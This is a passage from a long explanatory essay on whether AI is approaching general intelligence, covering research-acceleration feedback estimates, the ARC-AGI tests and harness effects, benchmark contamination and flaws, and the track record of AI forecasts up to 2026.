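Here *r* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort both roughly tripled each year in their data, so they set *r* to 1. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A 2.7-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 6.5 points to the index, so *c* is 6.5. The remaining term, *e*, is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the index. It has to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

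They then estimate the productivity gain per point from Anthropic's own models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did in early 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive, which works out to a compounded gain of about 9 percent per point. A gain of 15 percent per point would have made them more than nine times as productive.

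At 9 percent the product is about 0.56. An outside boost to research then produces a further 0.56 of its own effect, then 0.56 of that, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.56), or about 2.3 times the original gain. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic therefore doesn't show that the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself. In this model, growth would still slow down if companies stopped adding researchers and computing power.

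Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and other reasonable inputs can reverse the result. They cite one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still tripled, *r* would be about 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7 percent, below their own estimate of 9 percent. But research effort may have grown faster too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

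The engineers' reports are probably too high as well. In an earlier METR trial, which Sarma and colleagues describe, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. If Claude has only doubled productivity, each point added about 4 percent. But Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point is rising, so an average since early 2025 probably understates the current effect. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

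### Can AI invent what it lacks?

Faster research helps only if it leads toward whatever is missing, and the RAND report raised the possibility that current systems can't "invent the architectures that would" reach AGI. Sarma and colleagues reason that combining neural networks with symbols, or building a good model of the world, may take a creative leap that LLMs can't reliably make.

Cunningham and colleagues take a similar possibility seriously. The feedback loop needs only the narrow abilities that improve algorithms, and AI could get much better at those without improving as quickly at other work. The loop might also run out of easy gains. For example, if a program already uses half of its chips' available capacity, optimization can at most double its speed. They think AI agents might do well at improvements that a benchmark can confirm but remain less effective at finding ways for models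 to learn efficiently in new environments, which is close to what Sutskever and Chollet think is missing.

The objection is weaker if it means that only a general intelligence can design another general intelligence. Evolution produced the human brain without any intelligence, through variation and selection. An AI system could likewise find a better learning method by testing an enormous number of candidates, and Cunningham and colleagues accept that a narrow system optimizing for benchmark scores might find one by chance. But evolution had hundreds of millions of years, whereas AI researchers have to pay for each experiment, and some ideas show their value only in large, expensive training runs. Researchers would also need a test that rewards general ability, or the search would produce systems that are good only at the test.

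The objection also doesn't rule out a partnership between AI and human researchers. If AI agents write the code and run the experiments, researchers can test their own unusual ideas sooner, which shortens the wait for a new paradigm even if every important idea comes from a human.

There is also some evidence about whether AI can supply ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison of decisions about what to do next in AI research, in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025. They also cite a study that found AI-generated research ideas rated highly compared with human ones, and another that found weaknesses in both the judgement and the execution of AI systems doing research. The claim that AI lacks all research judgement is probably wrong, though choosing the next experiment well is different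 from starting a new paradigm.

A clear counterexample to the objection would be a learning method that needed far less data than today's and that an AI system found without a researcher choosing the problem. Anthropic doesn't seem to have had one by October 2026. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarized METR's findings. He wrote that METR had concluded AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own", but thought development could accelerate further.

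## Do test scores measure movement toward general intelligence?

METR judged the acceleration at Anthropic partly by benchmark scores, and most claims that AI is getting closer to AGI rest on scores of some kind. Hardly anyone disputes that scores have risen, but people disagree about what the rise is evidence for. Like any early success, a high score is evidence that present methods lead to general AI only if it is more likely when they do than when they don't.

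### How far a score should move someone

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a reader thinks the current approach has a 30 percent chance of being enough to reach general AI, so her odds are 3 to 7. An AI system then passes a hard exam. She thinks a pass was 90 percent likely if the approach is enough and 60 percent likely if it isn't, because a system could also pass by knowing an enormous number of facts. By Bayes' rule, the pass multiplies her odds by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and raises her estimate from 30 to 39 percent.

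On a different test, she might have put the chance of a pass at only 10 percent if the route is blocked. A pass would then multiply her odds by nine and raise her estimate to 79 percent.

Developers can make a good test worse by preparing for it. Suppose thorough preparation gives a 90 percent chance of passing whether or not the route suffices, and the reader thinks there is a chance *q* that the developer prepared in this way. The chance of a pass on a blocked route is then

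0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*).

If *q* is 10 percent, the pass raises her estimate to 68 percent instead of 79. If *q* is 50 percent, the pass raises her estimate to only 44 percent.

Weak results can add up to strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Four test passes that each multiply the odds by 1.5 would raise a probability of 30 percent to 68 percent. If companies train for whichever test is popular, that one cause explains all four passes, and the last three add almost nothing to the first.

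### Puzzles made to resist memorization

Chollet designed the ARC puzzles so that a system couldn't solve them from memory. In each task of the first version, ARC-AGI-1 (2019), the test taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other and applies it to a new grid. The rules use only ideas such as objects, symmetry and basic geometry. Every task has its own rule and gives too few examples for statistical learning. The official scores come from tasks that developers never see. The average task takes a person about 30 seconds.

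The test stayed hard for AI for five years. In the first contest, in 2020, the winners solved about 20 percent of the private tasks with a program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations. LLMs did worse, rising from 0 percent with GPT-3 in 2020 to only 5 percent with GPT-4o in 2024, according to a comment by Chollet quoted in Willison (2024). Then, in December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent, or 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing power. Although OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice tasks, Chollet called the result a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities".

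The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reports in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that even in March 2026, LLMs that didn't reason at length before answering still did badly on the 2019 puzzles. So bigger LLMs alone didn't solve the puzzles, though systems built on LLMs eventually did. Whether this counts for or against "the present route" depends on whether long reasoning is part of that route or a new discovery.

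ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same format but rules that take several steps to work out. People took about five minutes per task. The best entry in that year's contest scored 24 percent. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 97.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, according to the news site The Decoder.

The foundation suspects that frontier models had been trained on ARC-style puzzles. A developer can have a model invent such puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked, then repeat this millions of times. This doesn't leak any private tasks, but it leaves few that are very different from the puzzles the model was trained on. The foundation's evidence comes from Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model. The testers gave it grids of plain numbers and didn't mention ARC or colours, but its reasoning referred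 to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the correct ARC colours for those numbers.

This shows that the model knew the format, but not how much of its score came from practice. A model could learn the colour code from web pages about ARC without training on any invented puzzles.

### From half a percent to 62.7

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has a few keys and a pointer, but no instructions. She has to find out what the controls and objects do and what counts as winning, and then win, usually within 20 minutes.

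The foundation took more precautions this time. It published 25 games and kept 110 hidden. The hidden games are harder and mostly work differently from the public ones. The foundation also checked that the games weren't variations on each other. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was no more than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

An AI system earns credit for each level according to how many actions it needs. If the human baseline is *h* actions and the system takes *a*, its credit is

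(*h*/*a*)²,

with a small bonus for beating the baseline. A system that takes twice as many actions as people therefore gets 25 percent, and one that takes five times as many gets 4 percent, at which point the testers stop it. Later levels count for more.

At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. Finishing a level earns at least 4 percent of that level's credit, so a score this low means the model finished very few levels, rather than many levels slowly. The squared formula also makes the later rise look steeper than it was. A system that already completes every level can go from 25 to 100 percent by halving the number of actions it takes.

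The foundation also states that people can solve 100 percent of the games, but a typical person may not be able to solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation could accept a game if at least two of them finished it.

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 and 99.9 percent in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains how GPT-6 Astra got its two scores.

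### One model, two scores

The two set-ups use different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and its moves back to the game. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write for itself. The Provider Adapter also saves its hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and compresses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI designed these memory features. ARC Prize ran Astra in both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort:

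| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the memory features on, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness. TNW also corrects its own published comparison of Astra's 99.9 percent with the 7.8 percent of OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The older model's score came from the Standard harness, so it should be compared with Astra's 62.7 percent in that harness.

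The foundation had good reason to distrust harnesses. Before launch, researchers at Duke University built one around a few public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The high score came from human knowledge of particular games.

But a harness can also be too sparse. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described the company's surprise that GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company credits with proving a long-standing conjecture in mathematics, did so badly at two-dimensional puzzle games. When OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and compression, the model scored 38.3 percent. Chollet accepted this kind of change. The Decoder quotes him as saying that general-purpose settings are fair if they "were not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and every customer can use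 them, as long as the testers report the settings and the cost.

The 62.7 percent figure is better for comparing companies' models, but 99.9 percent seems more relevant to whether systems built with present methods can do the task. An ordinary memory feature is part of such a system, just as a notebook is part of how a scientist works.

The most telling result may be the number of actions. On 96 percent of levels, Astra in the adapter needed fewer actions than the median person who completed the level, and it needed 51.7 percent fewer on average. Before launch, staff at ARC Prize, which designed the test, thought that even an AI that could solve the games would need much more trial and error than people. Their failed prediction is stronger evidence than a high score that everyone expected, because such a result was unlikely if the sceptical view was right.

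To solve the games, Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, in a compact notation it made up along the way, and used them to plan its moves. Marcus wants AI to work with symbols and LeCun wants it to have a model of the world, both of which LLMs supposedly lack. Astra, which is built on an LLM, made rough versions of both for itself, though only in the small, orderly world of a game.

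Measured by cost, it was less efficient than people. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 for each game they tried and another $5 if they solved it.

ARC Prize concludes that Astra is "meaningful progress towards generalization" but doesn't claim that it is AGI. It said at launch that a top score wouldn't prove AGI, so it didn't change its standard afterwards. The test's games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of life. *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's analysis of how earlier models failed, calls the test the "lowest common denominator" of what real tasks demand. If that description is right, failing the test is strong evidence that a system lacks general intelligence, but passing is much weaker evidence that it has it.

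Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further at the launch. He said that people might look back and decide AGI was created at about this time, and that "it might be about this model", as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. Chollet has called LLMs a dead end on the way to AGI, and in 2024 he said OpenAI had set progress back by five to ten years. Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* repeats the 2024 remark with approval. Chollet reviewed ARC Prize's account of Astra before it was published, and that account does not address whether LLMs are a dead end.

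### Mathematics and code

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of unpublished, research-level mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from mathematicians. A computer can check each answer. When the tier launched in July 2025, the best AI score was about 5 percent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent. It then solved the one problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

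The two scores come from different sets of problems. In June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42 percent of all its problems, and the new set kept 43 of the original 50 Tier 4 problems. Some early scores were therefore probably too low, since a system can't get credit for a right answer if the official one is wrong. But the errors can't explain much of the rise, because even if 42 percent of the original problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect system would have scored 58 percent, not 5.

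Memorization doesn't explain the results well either, at least for mathematics in general. If GPT-5.6 Sol really proved a conjecture that nobody had proved before, it had no proof to memorize. A better objection is that mathematics suits present methods unusually well. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation says that reasoning models succeed where they know the field and something can check their answers exactly, and mathematics meets both conditions. Someone who thinks the route is blocked could have expected high scores in mathematics anyway, so these scores are closer to the invented result that moved the reader from 30 to 39 percent than to the one that moved her to 79.

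The coding benchmark SWE-bench has a worse record. It consists of 2,294 problems that users reported in real Python projects, and a repair counts as correct if it passes the project's own tests. Leading systems were scoring nearly 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had checked, when OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026. Landgrebe and Smith describe the audit behind that decision. OpenAI examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them, including tests that rejected working repairs. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official repairs from memory.

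Memorized repairs raise the score, and faulty tests lower it. The subset has 500 problems, and OpenAI found flaws in about 82. If the tests for those problems rejected every repair that wasn't memorized, a perfect programmer would score 83.6 percent. A system near 80 percent would then be close to the maximum, and one above 83.6 percent would have to be remembering answers or getting lucky.

To limit memorization, SWE-bench Pro uses code that models were less likely to have seen. Leading models scored about 23 percent on it at release, compared with more than 70 percent for similar models on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith find the contrast striking, but they admit that the new problems are also longer and harder. Nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from memorization without knowing how much comes from difficulty.

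### When a measure becomes a target

Landgrebe and Smith think all these failures follow from Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once a government uses them to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the idea its familiar form, that a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

A company can optimize for a benchmark without training on the answers. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models, some companies privately tested many variants of a model and published only the best result. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants, and each score contains some random error. On average, the highest score will exceed their true level by about one and a half standard deviations of that error, even though the company hasn't improved the model.

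Outsiders often can't tell whether a model has already seen the test questions. In one experiment that Landgrebe and Smith cite, commercial models could guess one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question after researchers had removed it, which is hard to explain unless the models had seen the question. But a review of 55 studies found no method that detects contamination reliably in all its forms. Sarma and colleagues add that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release.

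Combining many tests helps only partly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes an index that gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general tasks. Averaging cancels errors peculiar to one test, but not errors that all the tests share, such as those that arise when developers train for popular benchmarks.

### Work without an answer key

Research is a harder test because nobody knows the answer in advance and no program can judge the quality of the work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave questions from two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar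 outcome.

The failure is informative because the engineering succeeded, and that is the only part most coding benchmarks test. But the study had only two cases, and an agent that produces acceptable research 30 percent of the time would fail both 49 percent of the time. Both models are also older than Astra, so the study needs to be repeated with the newest models.

OpenAI has much more data on its internal research. In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), Naam read OpenAI's chart of real research tasks as flat, while benchmark scores were rising rapidly. The company's figures up to October, discussed earlier, look better for long tasks but not for reliability.

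From March to September, the best score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games, rose from 0.5 to 62.7 percent in ARC Prize's official set-up. Agents also got better at research work, but by far less. A company manager who relied on the game score would have wrongly expected agents to be running most of the research by autumn.

The gap doesn't prove that the games are a bad test, since staff may have been handing over harder work. Game scores also measure the middle of the range poorly, because the squared formula gives almost no credit to a slow solution. But if learning an unfamiliar game is the main ingredient of general intelligence, the benefit should soon reach ordinary research. A gap that persists through another generation or two of models would suggest that it isn't the main ingredient.

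### Generality or targeting

The optimistic reading is that Chollet and his colleagues have tried three times to make a test that is easy for people and hard for AI, and AI has caught up each time. It took about five years with the first version, at most 16 months with the second and less than six months with the third. The same model that learned the games also solves research mathematics problems and writes software, which a set of narrow tricks seems unlikely to explain.

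On the other reading, the times got shorter because companies got richer and paid more attention to the tests. In *Generative AI vs. AGI* (Goertzel, 2023), Ben Goertzel, who popularized the term AGI, called LLMs "closed-scope" systems. They can do a huge range of tasks, but only of kinds that already appear on the internet. People can do some things outside any such range, which is why so much of what they now do online would have baffled everyone a century ago. A closed-scope system whose range kept growing could pass one test after another without ever being able to do a kind of task that was new to the internet.

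Astra's result counts against a simple version of the targeting explanation, because the hidden games worked differently from the public ones. It doesn't rule out a subtler version, in which developers trained a model on thousands of invented games of the same general type. The foundation admits that it can only try to discount this possibility. During testing, the hidden games also pass through a company's own servers, which the foundation regards as a small risk of leakage.

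The sequence of versions can't settle the matter either, because the foundation chooses tasks that are "easy for humans, hard for AI" (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). A new version will start near zero however capable AI has become, provided that such tasks still exist, so a low initial score isn't evidence that AI is far from general intelligence. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the three versions, describes each one as a response to weaknesses that progress on the last had revealed. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it doesn't show how many there are.

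In 2024, Chollet suggested that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. The foundation, which tried 414 candidate games on people before choosing 135, could turn this idea into a measurement. It could run the best AI on every candidate that people found easy, including those it would otherwise discard, and publish the share that the AI failed. If that share fell from 90 percent to 10 percent over several years, with new designers each time, the gap between people and AI would be closing. If it stayed at 90 percent, AI would have been mastering each published set but little beyond it.

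### A bet that both sides could accept

Game results would probably not persuade someone who thinks the missing ability is judgement, so the trial should also include research. After the AI's training has ended, an independent group could collect 20 unpublished research questions from several fields. An AI agent and a capable newcomer to the field would each work on every question, with the same tools and budget. The researchers who supplied the questions would decide which results to accept, without knowing who produced each one.

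Suppose they accept half of the newcomers' results, and the AI passes if they accept at least eight of its 20. An AI as good as the newcomers would pass about 87 percent of the time. An AI whose results were acceptable only a fifth of the time would pass about 3 percent of the time. So 20 questions are enough to tell these two AIs apart, though two would be too few.

The sides would have to agree on a date and on what counts as the same method. Today's methods might be enough but need more than a year, so a failure by next year should change people's estimates only a little. Suppose the date is the end of 2028 and, again with invented numbers, that an AI built with today's methods has a 60 percent chance of passing by then if those methods are enough and 5 percent if they aren't. Someone who starts out 30 percent confident that they are enough should move to 84 percent after a pass and 15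 percent after a failure.

A sceptic whose estimate would stay at 30 percent after a system passed the trial thinks that methods that can't lead to general AI are just as likely to pass, and should name a harder trial now. An optimist whose estimate wouldn't change after a failure should give a later date by which a failure would change it.

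## How earlier forecasts and earlier doubts turned out

Nobody has run such a trial yet, so the best way to judge whom to trust is to look at each side's past predictions. Both sides have made confident predictions that turned out to be wrong.

### Always twenty years away

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala studied 257 predictions about AI from 1950 onward, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong turned each date into a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the year with a 50 percent chance of human-level AI if the forecaster gave odds.

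The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. About a third fell 16 to 25 years after the prediction. Fifteen had already passed without human-level AI, and those predictions had looked much like the rest. The predictions gave little support to a popular theory that forecasters expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Only 12 of the 55 predictions for which the researchers could estimate life expectancy gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

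The most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, came from a spreadsheet error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explains that the column they used seems to have recorded whether a prediction rested on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it. Rodney Brooks and the futurist Ray Kurzweil appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the data. In AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, he reports that 54 percent of AGI researchers' predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent of other AI researchers' predictions. So the tendency to say "about twenty years" is real, and it is strongest among people who chose to work on AGI.

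It can be rational to predict decade after decade that AGI is twenty years away. If AGI has the same chance of arriving every year, the median wait stays the same until it arrives. A median of 20 years means a yearly chance of about 3.4 percent. At that rate, the chance of going 60 years without AGI is one in eight, so the long wait since the 1950s counts against the estimate without ruling it out.

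Published AI predictions come mostly from people who want to make them. This may weaken the lesson people often draw from this history, described by Open Philanthropy (2016), that AI has been overhyped repeatedly and current forecasts are probably too optimistic. In the early 1970s the computer scientist Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many people as had made the well-known predictions of that era. Most respondents thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, and they were right. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted the whole survey as one prediction.

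They had expected forecasters to do badly anyway, because experts are most reliable when they get quick feedback, which AGI forecasters never do. They also thought people can predict the results of steady work much better than they can predict new ideas. Many forecasters extrapolated from the growth of computing power to a date for AGI without showing that no new ideas were needed.

A more careful forecast of this kind erred in the other direction. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated when developers could afford enough computing power to train an AI comparable to the brain. A comment under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes Scott Alexander's later review, which found that she predicted spending and hardware prices well. But she assumed that algorithms would become 30 percent more efficient each year, and the figure was closer to 200 percent. Over five years, efficiency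 would grow about 4-fold at the rate she assumed and about 240-fold at 200 percent a year.

### Radiologists and robotaxis

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he added that it might take ten.

In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, as Deena Mousa reported in the magazine Works in Progress. Regulators had approved hundreds of AI tools for reading scans, but radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, and one study found that they spent only 36 percent of their time interpreting images. Even if software interpreted the images instantly, each radiologist could do at most about 1.6 times as much work. Hinton told the New York Times that year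 that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Carmakers made similar mistakes. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel in ride-hailing service by 2021, but it closed its self-driving venture in 2022. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025, with a few cars and an employee in each one.

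Anyone who concluded from the missed deadlines that driverless taxis would never work would also have been wrong. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. Its fleet was about 2,500 cars in late 2025, one four-hundredth of what Musk had promised for 2020, but in February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas.

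These cases count against forecasts that treat a good demonstration as nearly a finished product. They are weaker evidence about when a laboratory will first build an AGI, because much of the delay came from rare dangerous situations, regulation and the parts of the job that the demonstrations didn't cover. But anyone who defines AGI as able to do people's actual jobs should expect similar delays.

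### What AI supposedly couldn't do

Doubters have been overconfident too. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) covers both the Dartmouth workshop's optimism and Dreyfus's criticism in its case studies, and concludes that experts in general were too sure of themselves.

Gary Marcus opened his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" with Hinton's remark about radiologists, and wrote that deep learning might already be reaching the limits of scaling. At the time, the best published score on the Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) test was about 60 percent, and a year later GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best score rose from about 7 percent to 50 percent within four months of the essay.

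Marcus was wrong almost at once if the wall meant that scores would stop rising, but he had mostly been writing about reliability, and his essay gave no score or date that could settle the matter. His more definite predictions were often right. In December 2022 he correctly predicted that GPT-4 would still make things up and reason unreliably. He also correctly predicted that 2024 would bring no GPT-5 and no robust cure for false statements. Late that year, though, OpenAI's reasoning models arrived and began another rapid rise in scores.

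In January 2022, Yann LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it, because no text explained this. Within about a year, OpenAI's models were correctly answering what would happen to the object. This counts against his way of judging what text can teach, but it doesn't refute his broader view that models need to learn from more than text.

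In 2022 a reader of Astral Codex Ten bet Scott Alexander that in June 2025 image models would still be unable to combine objects as instructed. One test prompt asked for a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander claimed victory after three months and had to withdraw the claim, but he won before the deadline. The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar bet in January 2023, after ChatGPT got a D on his midterm exam. He bet that no AI would get A's on five out of six of his exams by 2029. GPT-4 got an A on the same midterm that March.

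These doubters may have been right that the systems they tested lacked some ability, but they were wrong about which tasks required it. They all chose a task that systems of the time failed and assumed that it depended on the missing ability. A prediction that AI will fail at a task is therefore useful only if the doubter also explains why a system couldn't do the task without that ability.

Lists of failed doubts are selective in the same way as lists of failed forecasts, because people remember the embarrassing mistakes. Nobody keeps a list of the tasks that sceptics in 2022 correctly expected AI to still fail at in 2026.

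### Forecasts with a scorecard

Forecasting contests avoid that problem because the organizers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a report on an early survey of AI researchers, noted that the predicted dates for many of the survey's milestones fell within the next decade, so the experts' forecasts could be checked against what happened.

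In mid-2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt had professional forecasters predict the best score on the MATH benchmark for June 2022. They expected 12.7 percent, and many thought anything over 20 percent extremely unlikely. The actual best score was 50 percent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that forecasters underestimated progress again in the contest for 2023, and that AI experts underestimated it even more.

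A larger study brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting other events, in 2022. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the time it did so, in July 2025. Experts had given it 8.6 percent. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent and experts 24.6 percent. (The four results partly share a cause, so they are less than four separate surprises.)

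The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they didn't underestimate technology in general. Experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the existing trend on each question.

People who follow AI closely have done better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviewed 421 people's predictions of where AI would be at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030.

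| Measure | When they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

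The forecasters' worst miss was revenue, which they underestimated by almost half. Cotra, who came third, wrote in Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too bullish about benchmarks and much too bearish about revenue. This counts against the common claim that enthusiasts overrate how useful AI will be. The faulty problems that OpenAI later found in SWE-bench Verified may explain part of the forecasters' overestimate on that benchmark.

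The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts is still too cautious. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

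That conclusion is probably right, but this result is weak evidence for it. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, each solving at most one. GPT-5.2 solved only two that no earlier model had.

A later question gives better support. In the spring of 2026, the median expert on the panel predicted that METR's 80 percent time horizon would be 3.4 hours at the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April. Before the survey closed in May, METR had measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours.

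### AI 2027 on its own schedule

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then AI research during 2027. Eli Lifland, one of its main writers, said on the AXRP episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the team had seen no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through.

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on quantitative measures was at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, below the predicted 85 percent, and AI was speeding up research much less than the group had assumed.

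The grade depends on how the group averages its results. Weighting each prediction equally, rather than each category, raises the mean from about 65 to 75 percent and the median to 84 percent. The group prefers the lower figure because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power.

By August the AI Futures Project had raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 percent. It had also dropped some older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks, so the two estimates aren't directly comparable. It admitted that its account of mid-2026 was "more of a miss", because China had not merged its AI companies into one national project. Its largest numerical error was expecting the public to be much more worried about AI than polls showed.

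The results so far suggest that the group understood the short-term trends well but expected them to move faster than they have. They provide less evidence about the scenario's most disputed claim, that automated coding leads to superintelligence within months. The scenario sets this in late 2027.

The group's forecasts for AGI have moved in both directions. It defines AGI as an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) and the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) give these medians:

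| When they forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In August 2026 they moved their dates slightly earlier again. They also clarified that the forecasts now assume progress as fast as is technically possible, so a government slowdown wouldn't count against them.

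Newspapers reported in January 2026 that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast to 2034, which doesn't match these figures. The group says that several newspapers presented the default output of its model, which used Lifland's settings, as Kokotajlo's view. The newspapers also compared that output with 2027, which had been the single most likely year in the group's earlier forecast. A forecast's median can be later than its most likely year, because most of the probability can be spread over the years that follow. Kokotajlo's median did move later during 2025, by about two and a half years, and then moved earlier by about a year and a half.

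Aschenbrenner's essays have a similar record. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) counts three of his major predictions as on track, four as open or too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

### Which dates moved earlier

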